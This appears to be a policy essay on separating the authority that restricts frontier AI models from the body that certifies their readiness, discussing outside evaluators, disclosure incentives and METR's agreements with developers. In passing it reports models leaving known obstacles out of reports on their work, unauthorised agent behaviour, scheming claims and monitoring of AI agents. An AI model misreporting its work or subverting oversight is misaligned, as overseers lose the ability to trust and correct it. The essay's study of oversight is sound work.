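# Separating the authority that restricts AI systems from the body that certifies readiness

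## Who restricts AI systems and who judges when to lift the restrictions

The companies that train the most capable AI models restrict those models, and in 2026 the US government began to do so too. A restriction may cover who can use a model, how the company uses it internally, what the model may do without a person checking, or whether training continues. Most restrictions are designed to be temporary and last until someone, usually the party that imposed them, judges that the model and its safeguards are good enough. Several proposals would give that judgement to another body, and a few are already in use.

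A case from the summer of 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell who made the judgement. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that in June, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI offered its new GPT-5.6 models only to customers the US government had cleared. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) puts the first group at about 20 partners. The worry was cybersecurity. The flagship model, Sol, had improved most at finding and exploiting software flaws, though OpenAI's own tests put it below the "Critical" level in the company's rulebook. Against the Firefox and Chrome browsers, it found the beginnings of an exploit but never produced a working one.

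A testing centre in the Commerce Department then examined the models further, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source confirmed that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a broad launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The official pointed to an executive order of 2 June that bars mandatory federal licensing of AI models before release.

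According to one account, the government found GPT-5.6 ready; according to the other, OpenAI did, after some voluntary meetings. Neither account makes clear what would have happened if the government's testers had been dissatisfied.

### Four things a restriction can cover

The restriction holder is whoever imposes a restriction and can lift it. For public release, that is normally the frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at first considered its Mythos class too dangerous to release because of its skill at finding security weaknesses (Nolan, 2026). On 9 June 2026 it put one model of that class, Fable 5, on general sale and kept another, Mythos 5, for vetted partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself judged Fable 5 safe enough for the public because of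 new guardrails. Later that month the Commerce Department also became a restriction holder when it barred foreigners from the two models. Anthropic disputed the order but had to take both models offline.

Developers run their newest models on their own research, software and operations, even when the public cannot use them, and the developer alone controls restrictions on that internal use. This matters more now that some developers may stop releasing their most capable models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, reports that staff at both companies have debated whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The models behind the year's best-known security incident, the July break-in at the model-sharing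 platform Hugging Face, were unreleased OpenAI models in an internal test, so withholding them from the public did not prevent the break-in.

Developers also restrict what AI agents can do. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, running programs and using websites, and developers limit its permissions, run it in sealed-off computing environments and monitor it. OpenAI monitors all work in which its GPT-6 Astra model uses tools, both inside the company and among customers. It estimated that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work, according to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report from the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. That cost gives developers a continuing reason to monitor less. They can also loosen these restrictions without telling anyone outside the company, since an engineer can simply widen a permission or a team can sample fewer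 logs.

The broadest restriction is on development itself. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It then resumed part of the work but kept its largest planned run on hold. In September it paused training of its most advanced models again. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company as saying that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI imposed both pauses on itself, and under this statement it would also judge when to lift the September one.

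### The readiness verdict and its four jobs

A readiness verdict is the judgement that a system is safe enough, or trusted enough, for a given restriction to be lifted. The certifier is whichever body gives that verdict, whether or not it also has authority over the restriction. The verdict involves four jobs, which different bodies can do: writing the criteria, gathering the evidence (for an AI model, by running tests and reading logs), weighing the evidence against the criteria to reach the verdict, and acting on the verdict by releasing the model or refusing to.

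OpenAI did all four when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026. Its researchers raised the concerns, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, announced that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which OpenAI had set itself. OpenAI had to balance the model's greater persistence in completing tasks against unauthorised behaviour. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, and said that such choices "should not solely depend on the company's voluntary process".

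Seven weeks later OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and this time an outsider had done part of one job. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, received access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release. Its most important finding concerned a version of the model without the separate filters that OpenAI places around it. Earlier models in that stripped-down state had refused requests on SecureBio's screening-evasion benchmark, which checks whether a model will help someone get round biosecurity screening. This one rarely refused. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request on the task. (Versions with the full set of production safeguards had refused throughout.)

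That effect is real, and it came from separating the gathering of evidence. OpenAI kept the other three jobs. It wrote the risk thresholds, judged whether the model met them, and decided to release. In passages that *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes from the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, OpenAI writes "we determined" that the model meets one threshold and not another. The card also reports that the new models were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Accurate reporting was among the concerns that experts had discussed when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1. The model may have improved enough in other ways, or the standard for release may have changed. It is hard for outsiders to tell which, because OpenAI set the criteria, reached the verdict and made the decision.

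The GPT-5.6 case can be divided into the same jobs. The Commerce Department's centre gathered evidence, OpenAI carried out the launch, and critics complained that the government had published no criteria. The White House and the anonymous source disagreed only about the third job.

### Lifting too early and keeping too long

If a certifier lifts a restriction too early, a dangerous system may reach the public or escape control on the company's own network. Keeping the restriction too long deprives people of something useful. Security teams, for example, could have used GPT-5.6 in June to find flaws in their own software. This second error is harder to see, because lifting a restriction early can cause an incident with a known date and victim, while nobody records the work that customers would have done with a model they never got.

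A developer earns money from releasing its models, so it is inclined to lift restrictions early, even if everyone involved is honest. Employees with direct knowledge of the unreleased models told Mills that they fear executives will choose profits over safety. OpenAI was under financial pressure around the time of its August pause. 刘 reported that its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second, and that some investors were disappointed with its revenue growth.

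This is only a tendency, though. OpenAI stopped its training runs and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra at some commercial cost. Sceptics of the August pause said that a company might cite safety to cover for a training run that had gone badly, and that the two look the same from outside. Even if their suspicion is wrong, their complaint about the evidence seems fair, and it means that a developer that judges itself cannot easily convince others it has judged well.

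An authority that gains power from a restriction tends instead to keep it in place. While the government was approving GPT-5.6's customers, critics pointed out that a system with no published criteria and no appeal would let officials decide which companies reach the market. Roytburg and Nolan report that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called it an "informal" licensing regime "with no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power". These critics identified an opportunity for abuse, but the restriction ended in about two weeks, which suggests the government was not trying to prolong it.

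Being a company or a government does not by itself determine whether a body favours keeping or lifting restrictions. Mills describes a proposal, popular with some insiders, to keep the strongest models inside the top AI companies and give outsiders access only through finished products. The developer of the most capable system in existence would then be its only direct user, and might favour keeping the restriction on release because it found it quite profitable.

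### Designs that move the judgement

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues made the general case for outside checking in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor requested. Under their motto, "trust but verify," companies would disclose more about their systems and others would independently verify the safety claims. Proposed designs differ in which of the four jobs they reassign.

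Outside evaluators, who test a developer's models or practices without being part of the developer, gather some of the evidence. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures what AI agents can do by themselves and examines how developers control them. Apollo Research, a safety research group, looks for deception and related behaviour in models. Such evaluators mostly have negotiated access, meaning they see what the developer has agreed to show them, usually a model reached through an external interface. In an embedded assessment, they work inside the company with access like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR piloted the first such assessment at Anthropic in March 2026.

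Government institutes do similar testing with public money and, sometimes, access to secret information. The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which examined GPT-5.6, is part of the Commerce Department.

Precommitted criteria are conditions for lifting or tightening a restriction, written down before the case arises. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which defines the "Critical" level, is one example. Such criteria can make it harder to change the standard unnoticed, even if the developer keeps every role, including imposing restrictions and judging when to lift them.

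Legislators have focused more on who does the checking. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks. Some proposals go further and would create independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems.

Two more designs come from outside AI. A sunset review puts an expiry date on a law, power or agency, so that it lapses unless someone renews it. This is meant to prevent restrictions from being kept too long, since they end if nobody acts. Courts and tribunals can also review whether a restriction should continue, as they do for people in detention. The outcome then depends largely on deference, the reviewer's practice of accepting the original judgement unless it is clearly wrong. Medicine and auditing have long experience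 of examiners whom one side picks and pays.

### Five tests of independence

"Independent" is a word that nearly every evaluator uses and that means little without particulars. Five questions supply them.

1. Who selects the evaluator? A developer that chooses its evaluator can choose a different one next time.
2. Who pays? Money from the developer gives an evaluator a reason to stay welcome, and money from a government brings the government's priorities along.
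3. Who controls access? When METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's offices, they could not query the model involved, Charnock and colleagues note.
4. Who controls publication? A redaction right lets the developer remove information from the evaluator's published report. Editorial control is the power to decide what the report concludes and how it says so, and an evaluator can concede the first while keeping the second.
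5. Does the verdict bind? Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety policies provide for external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI's "when available and feasible". Wording like that leaves it to the developer whether there will be an outside opinion at all.

Most of these bodies have independence or authority in some respects but not others. SecureBio published its account of GPT-6.2 Astra under its own name, but OpenAI supplied the access and kept the power to decide. CAISI does not need developers' fees, but according to the White House, its testing is voluntary and its opinion is not binding. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic was binding and took two models off the market, but the department both controlled the restriction and certified readiness.

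## Why the holder of a restriction may misjudge readiness

The legal maxim *nemo iudex in sua causa* means that no one should be judge in their own cause. Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, traces it to the Roman code of Justinian and notes that an older code seems to have derived it from a rule against testifying for oneself. The leading common-law precedent, Bonham's Case of 1610, was about licensing. A college of physicians had statutory power to punish unlicensed practice, and the court held that the college could not be judge, minister and party at once.

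The maxim that no one should judge their own case applies even when everyone is honest. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that an arbitrator who profits from one side's victory has taken a bribe, "though an unavoidable bribe". Similarly, a developer with an interest in early release may judge an AI system ready too soon, and an authority with an interest in keeping its restrictions may judge it ready too late.

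### A threshold for lifting a restriction

Suppose a restriction holder must decide whether to lift a restriction on a system that is safe with probability p. Lifting it brings a benefit b if the system is safe and a harm h if it is unsafe, while keeping it brings neither. The expected gain from lifting is then pb − (1 − p)h, which is positive when p is greater than h/(b + h).

Suppose, for illustration, that b = 1 and h = 9. The threshold is then 9/10, so the holder should lift the restriction if it is more than 90% sure the system is safe.

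Suppose a developer gets the whole benefit but bears only a third of the harm, and other people bear the rest. For the developer, h is 3 and the threshold drops to 0.75. A different holder might bear all the harm but also lose 0.5 in power or standing whenever it lifts a restriction, whether or not the system proves safe. Its threshold is (h + 0.5)/(b + h), or 0.95.

The expected gain from lifting, as each of them would calculate it, looks like this:

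| Probability that the system is safe | Society as a whole | Developer bearing a third of the harm | Holder losing 0.5 by lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −2.0 | −0.2 | −2.5 |
| 0.80 | −1.0 | +0.2 | −1.5 |
| 0.93 | +0.3 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| 0.97 | +0.7 | +0.9 | +0.2 |

The developer wrongly releases the system in the 0.80 case, and the power-loving holder wrongly holds back the system in the 0.93 case. All three agree about the other two cases, where an impartial certifier would have changed nothing, so this kind of bias only matters for fairly close calls.

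This result also depends on the developer keeping the whole benefit. If customers got two thirds of it, the developer would weigh a third of the benefit against a third of the harm, and its threshold would return to 0.90. The bias comes from having a larger share of the benefit than of the harm. Legislators could therefore reduce it without creating a certifier, by making developers liable for more of the damage. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth, so liability is least effective for the largest disasters.

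### Why silence does not always give bad news away

So far everyone has agreed on p. In practice the developer has most of the evidence about p and can choose what to show.

An economic result called unravelling suggests that withholding test results may not help a developer much. Sanford Grossman published one version in 1981, and Milgrom (1981) published another in *Good News and Bad News*. Suppose a developer has run a safety test with a score from 0 to 100, all scores being equally likely. Everyone knows that it has a score, which it can prove but cannot fake. If developers always stayed silent, readers would assume an average score of 50, so any developer with more than 50 would do better to publish. Readers would then take silence to mean a score between 0 and 50 and assume 25, so everyone above 25 would publish too. This continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing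 to gain by publishing. In a 1979 working paper, Milgrom gave the example of a salesman whose buyers assume that any information he withholds is unfavourable to the product.

Voluntary disclosure fails when readers do not know how much evidence an AI developer has, so an outsider may be needed to make the evidence public. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes several models with this uncertainty, starting with one that Ronald Dye published in 1985. In Dye's model, the sender (here, the developer) may have no evidence and cannot prove that it has none.

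In the test example, suppose readers think there is only a 50% chance that the developer ran the test. A silent developer may have no result to report, so readers judge silence less harshly, and the process stops at a score of about 41. If a developer that scored 10 stays silent, readers will treat it as if it had scored about 41. If readers are 90% sure that the test took place, the stopping point falls to about 24. A rule that made developers list every test they had run, even without the results, would therefore have some of the effect of a rule that made them publish everything.

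Safety documents usually contain many results, which gives a developer more choice about what to disclose. In a 2003 model by Hyun Song Shin, the evidence is a set of good and bad signals, and the sender can reveal any subset. A developer could also avoid running a test that might go badly. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) studies senders who can secretly choose what to learn, and lists the cost of disclosure as another standard reason unravelling fails.

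Those costs can be legitimate. A detailed account of how a model got past biosecurity screening might help someone do the same. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, find that positive costs do not always prevent full disclosure, especially when extreme outcomes are fairly common. They also find that when costs are low or the underlying facts are very uncertain, disclosure becomes less likely as readers grow less certain what it costs the sender. This supports a short, public list of permitted reasons for redaction, since a vague appeal to security leaves readers unsure what disclosure would cost.

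People are also less suspicious than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory games in which senders disclosed good information and withheld bad information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of AI safety documents rarely get such feedback, because they seldom learn what a document left out.

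Hiring an outside evaluator does not solve this if the developer can edit what the evaluator publishes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the written commitments of 12 developers. All 12 scored 0% on committing to let outsiders write their reports independently and without suppression, including Anthropic, which scored highest on transparency about results, at 77%. These scores measure promises, and a developer may behave better than it has promised. Still, a report with no bad news gives readers little assurance that there was none.

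### Capture through repeat business

An outside certifier removes the developer's interest from the verdict only if the certifier has no similar interest. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few firms with a lot at stake will organise to influence a regulator, while millions of people with a little at stake each will not.

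In 1991, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modeled how a firm might induce an agency to hide what it finds. In their model, a legislature relies on the agency to learn the firm's costs, and the agency sometimes obtains proof that the firm could manage with less money. The agency cannot forge this proof but can hide it, and the firm will reward it for doing so, perhaps with a job later on. The legislature can offer the agency a larger reward for reporting the proof, or change the firm's contract so that the firm gains less when the proof is hidden. A certifier that discovers a flaw just before a model's release has the same kind of information to hide, and hiding it is worth more to the developer when the release is closer and the expected revenue is larger.

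A certifier paid by its clients can be biased without anyone offering a bribe. Suppose it expects five more assessments from a client, and that refusing to approve a model would cut its chance of keeping the client from 90% to 50%. The refusal then costs it two future fees in expectation. In the threshold model, a loss from refusing lowers the threshold for lifting the restriction, whereas a loss from lifting raises it. If the loss from refusing is worth 1 on the same scale as b and h, an otherwise impartial certifier will lift the restriction at (h − 1)/(b + h), or 0.80, which is most of the way from the right threshold to the developer's own. Experiments in other fields suggest that being paid by one side does bias assessors in practice.

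Access can have the same effect as money. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluations ended up helping the AI companies. A commenter who partly agreed defended the revolving door between companies and evaluators as a consequence of scarce expertise, as with Wall Street and its regulators, but thought a stronger criticism was that evaluators might fear losing access to models if they spoke out. An evaluator with only negotiated access has to worry about this even if it takes no money from the developer.

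Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions remain about the field's independence. In September, over 100 people signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which proposes that evaluators accept no payment that depends on their findings, have no other significant business with the developer, and have funding they can count on even after an unflattering report. It also proposes protection against retaliatory lawsuits. These conditions would make it less risky for evaluators to refuse certification, which is the right goal. However, the letter doesn't specify who would provide the funding, and some signatories work for evaluators that would benefit from it.

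### Reasons to leave the judgement where it is

Vermeule argues that the maxim is a misleading half-truth. Legislators draw their own districts, and judges rule on whether they themselves are biased. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the US Supreme Court allowed a state medical board to investigate doctors, bring charges against them and decide those charges. This was close to what the English court had condemned in Bonham's Case, but the Supreme Court accepted it, mainly because government needed the expertise such boards had built up.

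People with a stake in a decision have the strongest reason to learn about it, so removing them often removes knowledge as well. Suppose a developer's staff can sort models into two equally common groups, one with a 0.96 probability of being safe and the other with 0.80. An impartial outsider cannot tell the groups apart, so it assigns every model a probability of 0.88 and restricts them all, for a gain of zero. The developer, whose threshold is 0.75, releases them all, and society loses 0.2 per model on average, so the outsider does better. But if the second group has only a 0.70 probability of being safe, the biased developer does better than the outsider. It releases only the first group, for an average gain of 0.3 across all models, while the outsider still restricts everything and gains nothing.

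The obvious reply is to give outsiders better access. An impartial certifier who could sort the models as well as the staff would make the right decision in both versions of the example. But *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. Embedded assessments are meant to narrow this gap, but the first pilots, which Charnock and colleagues describe in later work, were small. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of its monitoring. The investigators at OpenAI had six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

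Impartial judges also require money and time. Vermeule gives the example of local tennis tournaments, where players call their own lines until the final rounds because nobody can afford that many referees. Developers change what their agents may do far more often than they release models, and no outside body could rule on every permission, so separation makes most sense for a small number of large decisions.

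A certifier can also be too cautious. If people blame it for every bad release and never thank it for a good one, it will count all of the harm and little of the benefit. If it counts a quarter of the benefit, the threshold rises from 0.90 to about 0.97. If it counts none, only certainty is enough. Critics of American drug regulation have made this complaint since the 1970s. Lawmakers could set deadlines, or require a certifier to publish its reasons for refusing and the benefits lost through delay. Neither would fully correct the imbalance, because lost benefits would still be harder to see than accidents.

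For now, the opposite danger seems more likely with AI, because most outside evaluators cannot block a release. A developer that keeps the final decision might use a favourable report to share the blame if something goes wrong. If the report cut the developer's share of the harm from a third to a sixth, its threshold for release would fall from 0.75 to 0.60, and the evaluator would make a reckless release more likely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

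The last objection is that a certifier with a veto develops interests of its own. Vermeule describes how a governor and state senate fired the chair of an independent districting commission for alleged bias, and argues that the threat alone of such a firing restrains other commissions. At the US Constitutional Convention, Madison thought it indecent for members of Congress to set their own pay, but feared they would depend on the states if the states paid them. In such cases, taking power from one self-interested body gives it to another.

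Using several certifiers would give any single gatekeeper less power, and in its letter the AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to bring in more than one organisation and let them say where they disagree. The rule for combining their verdicts then matters a great deal. Suppose each of three certifiers independently passes an unsafe model 10% of the time. If a developer needs only one approval, an unsafe model gets through 27% of the time. If it needs all three, that falls to 0.1%. But if each certifier also independently refuses 10% of safe models, requiring all three approvals blocks 27% of safe models.

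### Whether there is anything to verify yet

Both sides of this argument assume that a certifier would have something definite to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (25 September 2026), Cotra doubts this for loss-of-control risk, the danger that AI systems escape human control. Cotra works at METR, but the essay gives a personal view.

Cotra argues that what companies say about safety is too general for anyone to confirm or disprove. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but training may only have taught the model to do well on the benchmarks. It is also hard to limit the risk even a few months ahead, because AI that improves AI could suddenly become much more capable. Cotra thinks the industry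 will eventually need shared technical standards, enforced on everyone, and that writing them requires knowing what each company does now and how well it works.

Cotra wants outside investigators to spend less effort verifying claims and more producing evidence, and to publish as much of that evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy what works, which is hard for competitors to arrange privately. Scientists could check whether an evaluator did a good job, which would make it harder for a developer to get away with hiring a friendly one. Scientists outside the companies would also weigh safety against speed differently, since a catastrophe would harm them too and they gain much less than company staff from going faster.

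Outside scientists would be a useful counterweight to the developers, but they are not neutral. By the threshold formula, someone who bears all of the harm and gets little of the benefit will be too cautious, just like a certifier who gets blamed only for bad releases.

The proposal fits the theory of disclosure better. Investigators who publish their evidence and methods leave readers less to guess about, although a developer could still decide which questions the investigators may examine. Cotra acknowledges practical limits, including redactions to protect intellectual property. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in described its methods but left out the prompts and code. Cotra's earlier post, *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), discussed a much more radical version, from a proposed deal between the US and China, in which everyone could see nearly all AI research and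 rerun the experiments.

Apollo Research took a different view within a week. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around verifying or falsifying developers' safety claims, and Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
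2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it while in use inside the company.
4. The company would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

This is a good answer to the complaint that companies' claims are too vague, because evaluators can ask for better ones. Investigators could look for evidence against the first claim in the training environments and against the third in the logs. The second and fourth are much closer to the open questions that worry Cotra, because "strong" has no agreed meaning and it is hard to show that a company would catch reasoning it has never seen. A clean log supports the third claim only if the fourth is true.

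The two approaches overlap in practice, since anyone who checks these claims will also produce evidence. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence and expresses doubt that the same organisations should do both. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* proposes that companies publish risk reports, which are written assessments of the dangers and of the main weaknesses in their own safeguards, instead of safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe.

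Putting evidence first is difficult mainly because decisions cannot wait for the science. Cotra says that companies which carry on should manage their own safety as well as they can and slow down when necessary. In the meantime, they would keep judging their own readiness, with all the incentives that the threshold model describes. Publication would help by making those judgments easier to criticise, but it would not stop a release.

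### What the theory predicts and cannot measure

Some of these predictions can be tested. If they hold, developers that judge their own systems will err towards release, mostly in close cases. Published results will look better than the full set of results, and the gap will shrink when readers know which tests were run. Assessors who depend on a client will refuse approval less often than those who do not, and certifiers who are blamed only for accidents will approve too late.

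The model does not give the size of these effects, because nobody knows the real values of b and h or how much of each a developer bears. An outsider who sees only the decision also cannot tell bias from honest disagreement. A developer that bears a third of a harm of 9 behaves exactly like one that would bear all of it but believes the harm is only 3. A government that keeps a restriction at a probability of 0.93 may want to hold on to power, or it may sincerely believe that the harm would be 18, which puts the threshold at about 0.95.

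The probability is just as hard to estimate. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argued that tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot establish that it lacks one. This limitation matters most when the potential harm is very large. If the harm is 999 times the benefit, the right threshold is 0.999, but a developer that bears a third of the harm would use 0.997. The developer would then accept about three times too much risk, and no existing test could distinguish the two probabilities.

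## What agreements between developers and outside evaluators allow

An outside evaluator usually gets access to a frontier developer through an agreement that the developer was free to refuse. The agreement settles who does the work, what they can see and for how long, what they can publish, and how either side can end it. Most of what the public knows about these terms comes from short statements that evaluators attach to their reports. METR's statements are the most useful because it has worked with developers since 2023 and its terms have changed a good deal.

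### METR's terms before 2026

METR lists 15 reports, dated from March 2023 to September 2026, on what models can do by themselves. It produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that METR could test without permission because anyone can download them. METR needs the developer's permission to test a model that exists only on the company's servers, especially before release.

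According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, earlier arrangements with AI companies required METR to submit certain evaluation reports to the company for review and approval. A company with that right can ask for a softer conclusion and block the report if it doesn't get one.

By October 2025 METR was also reviewing documents that developers had written about themselves. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that its models were very unlikely to sabotage anything important. METR could compare the two and comment on what the public could not see, but it still had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust.

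### The pilot with four developers

In February and March 2026 METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It asked whether AI agents inside those companies could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on negotiating the agreements. The work went in four steps:

1. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. It also supplied non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.
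2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report, which no company had a right to approve. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after hearing their comments.

In the pilot, METR gained editorial control, but the companies still controlled the evidence. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on its earlier arrangements but adds that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

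The weakest term let a company leave for any reason, without METR announcing it, at any point before the company approved the release of its information. Outsiders can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left, so they can't hold its silence against it. Suppose one in four of the companies an evaluator examines has a serious problem, and half of those leave quietly. Only one in seven of the remaining companies then has a problem, so the published report makes the industry look safer than it is.

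The option to withdraw also gave each company more leverage in the third step, because a company that disliked a disclosure could still leave. METR let participants redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. It told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits that this judgment was subjective. The report omits several interesting supporting details without noting their removal.

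METR openly says it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relationships with companies. It says this affected the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, as well as smaller decisions. It had "a relatively high bar for what redactions we pushed back on", avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question.

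One commenter on the report took this to mean that METR had suppressed criticism to protect its relationships. That is a little stronger than what METR admitted, since a careful evaluator with no relationships to protect might also drop a claim it couldn't defend. The redactions are more worrying, because METR says it could have argued harder. No agreement required METR to hold back, so someone who read only the agreements would not have known that it did.

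### Two pledges and an argument about publication

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give "ongoing, employee-like access" to embedded evaluators such as METR (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other developers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

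Both companies also made promises about publication. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". But on 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. It cited two people familiar with the talks, who said the companies were worried about their trade secrets.

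The pledges and the bargaining are compatible if "editorial control" means control over conclusions but not over evidence. That distinction is hard to maintain, another person told Reuters, because the information a developer regards as crucial intellectual property can be the same information a reader needs to judge the risk. One example is how fast a company's models are improving, which competitors would want to know, as would anyone worried that AI development is getting out of control.

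The companies also worried that embedded evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having a company employee observe evaluators as they worked, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The ban on working at two companies at once seems reasonable, though awkward in a field with so few qualified people. Having an employee observe could do more damage, because an engineer who thinks a safety monitor is badly built is less likely to tell an evaluator so while a colleague takes notes.

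### Anthropic's terms

On 15 October, two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The company says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show evaluators the material and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

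METR's six-person team at Anthropic has company equipment and desks. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that its members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff, and that Anthropic has no veto over publication. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, says in the headline that the company will not be able to silence them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) gives more weight to the exception that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

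METR published three documents about Anthropic over the next three weeks, and they show how little can be predicted from a publication clause alone. The first came out on 20 October under the old terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole review and redact any part of it (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic redacted nothing. The authors clarified some wording and improved a method after its comments, but they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic had the draft.

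The other two appeared on 5 November, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from them. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used that right and whether any finding depended heavily on redacted information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and said that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

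The agreement with a veto produced an unredacted review, while the one with more freedom produced a report missing its best evidence, probably because its evaluators saw more confidential information and so had more to redact. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and call their review relatively lightweight. The November assessment drew on about fifteen interviews and on internal data about computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

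An unused veto can still affect what evaluators write. Jurkovic and colleagues can say that nothing important changed during Anthropic's review of the draft. But no outsider can know whether they wrote it differently because they knew a veto existed, and they might find it hard to say themselves.

The November terms still improved on the pilot's. The public knows that Anthropic removed a great deal of material and roughly what kind. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written under the same terms, also publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether its models might have crossed one of the company's warning thresholds. But readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence that almost nobody else can see. Cotra of METR had argued six weeks earlier that readers should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust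 their judgement calls.

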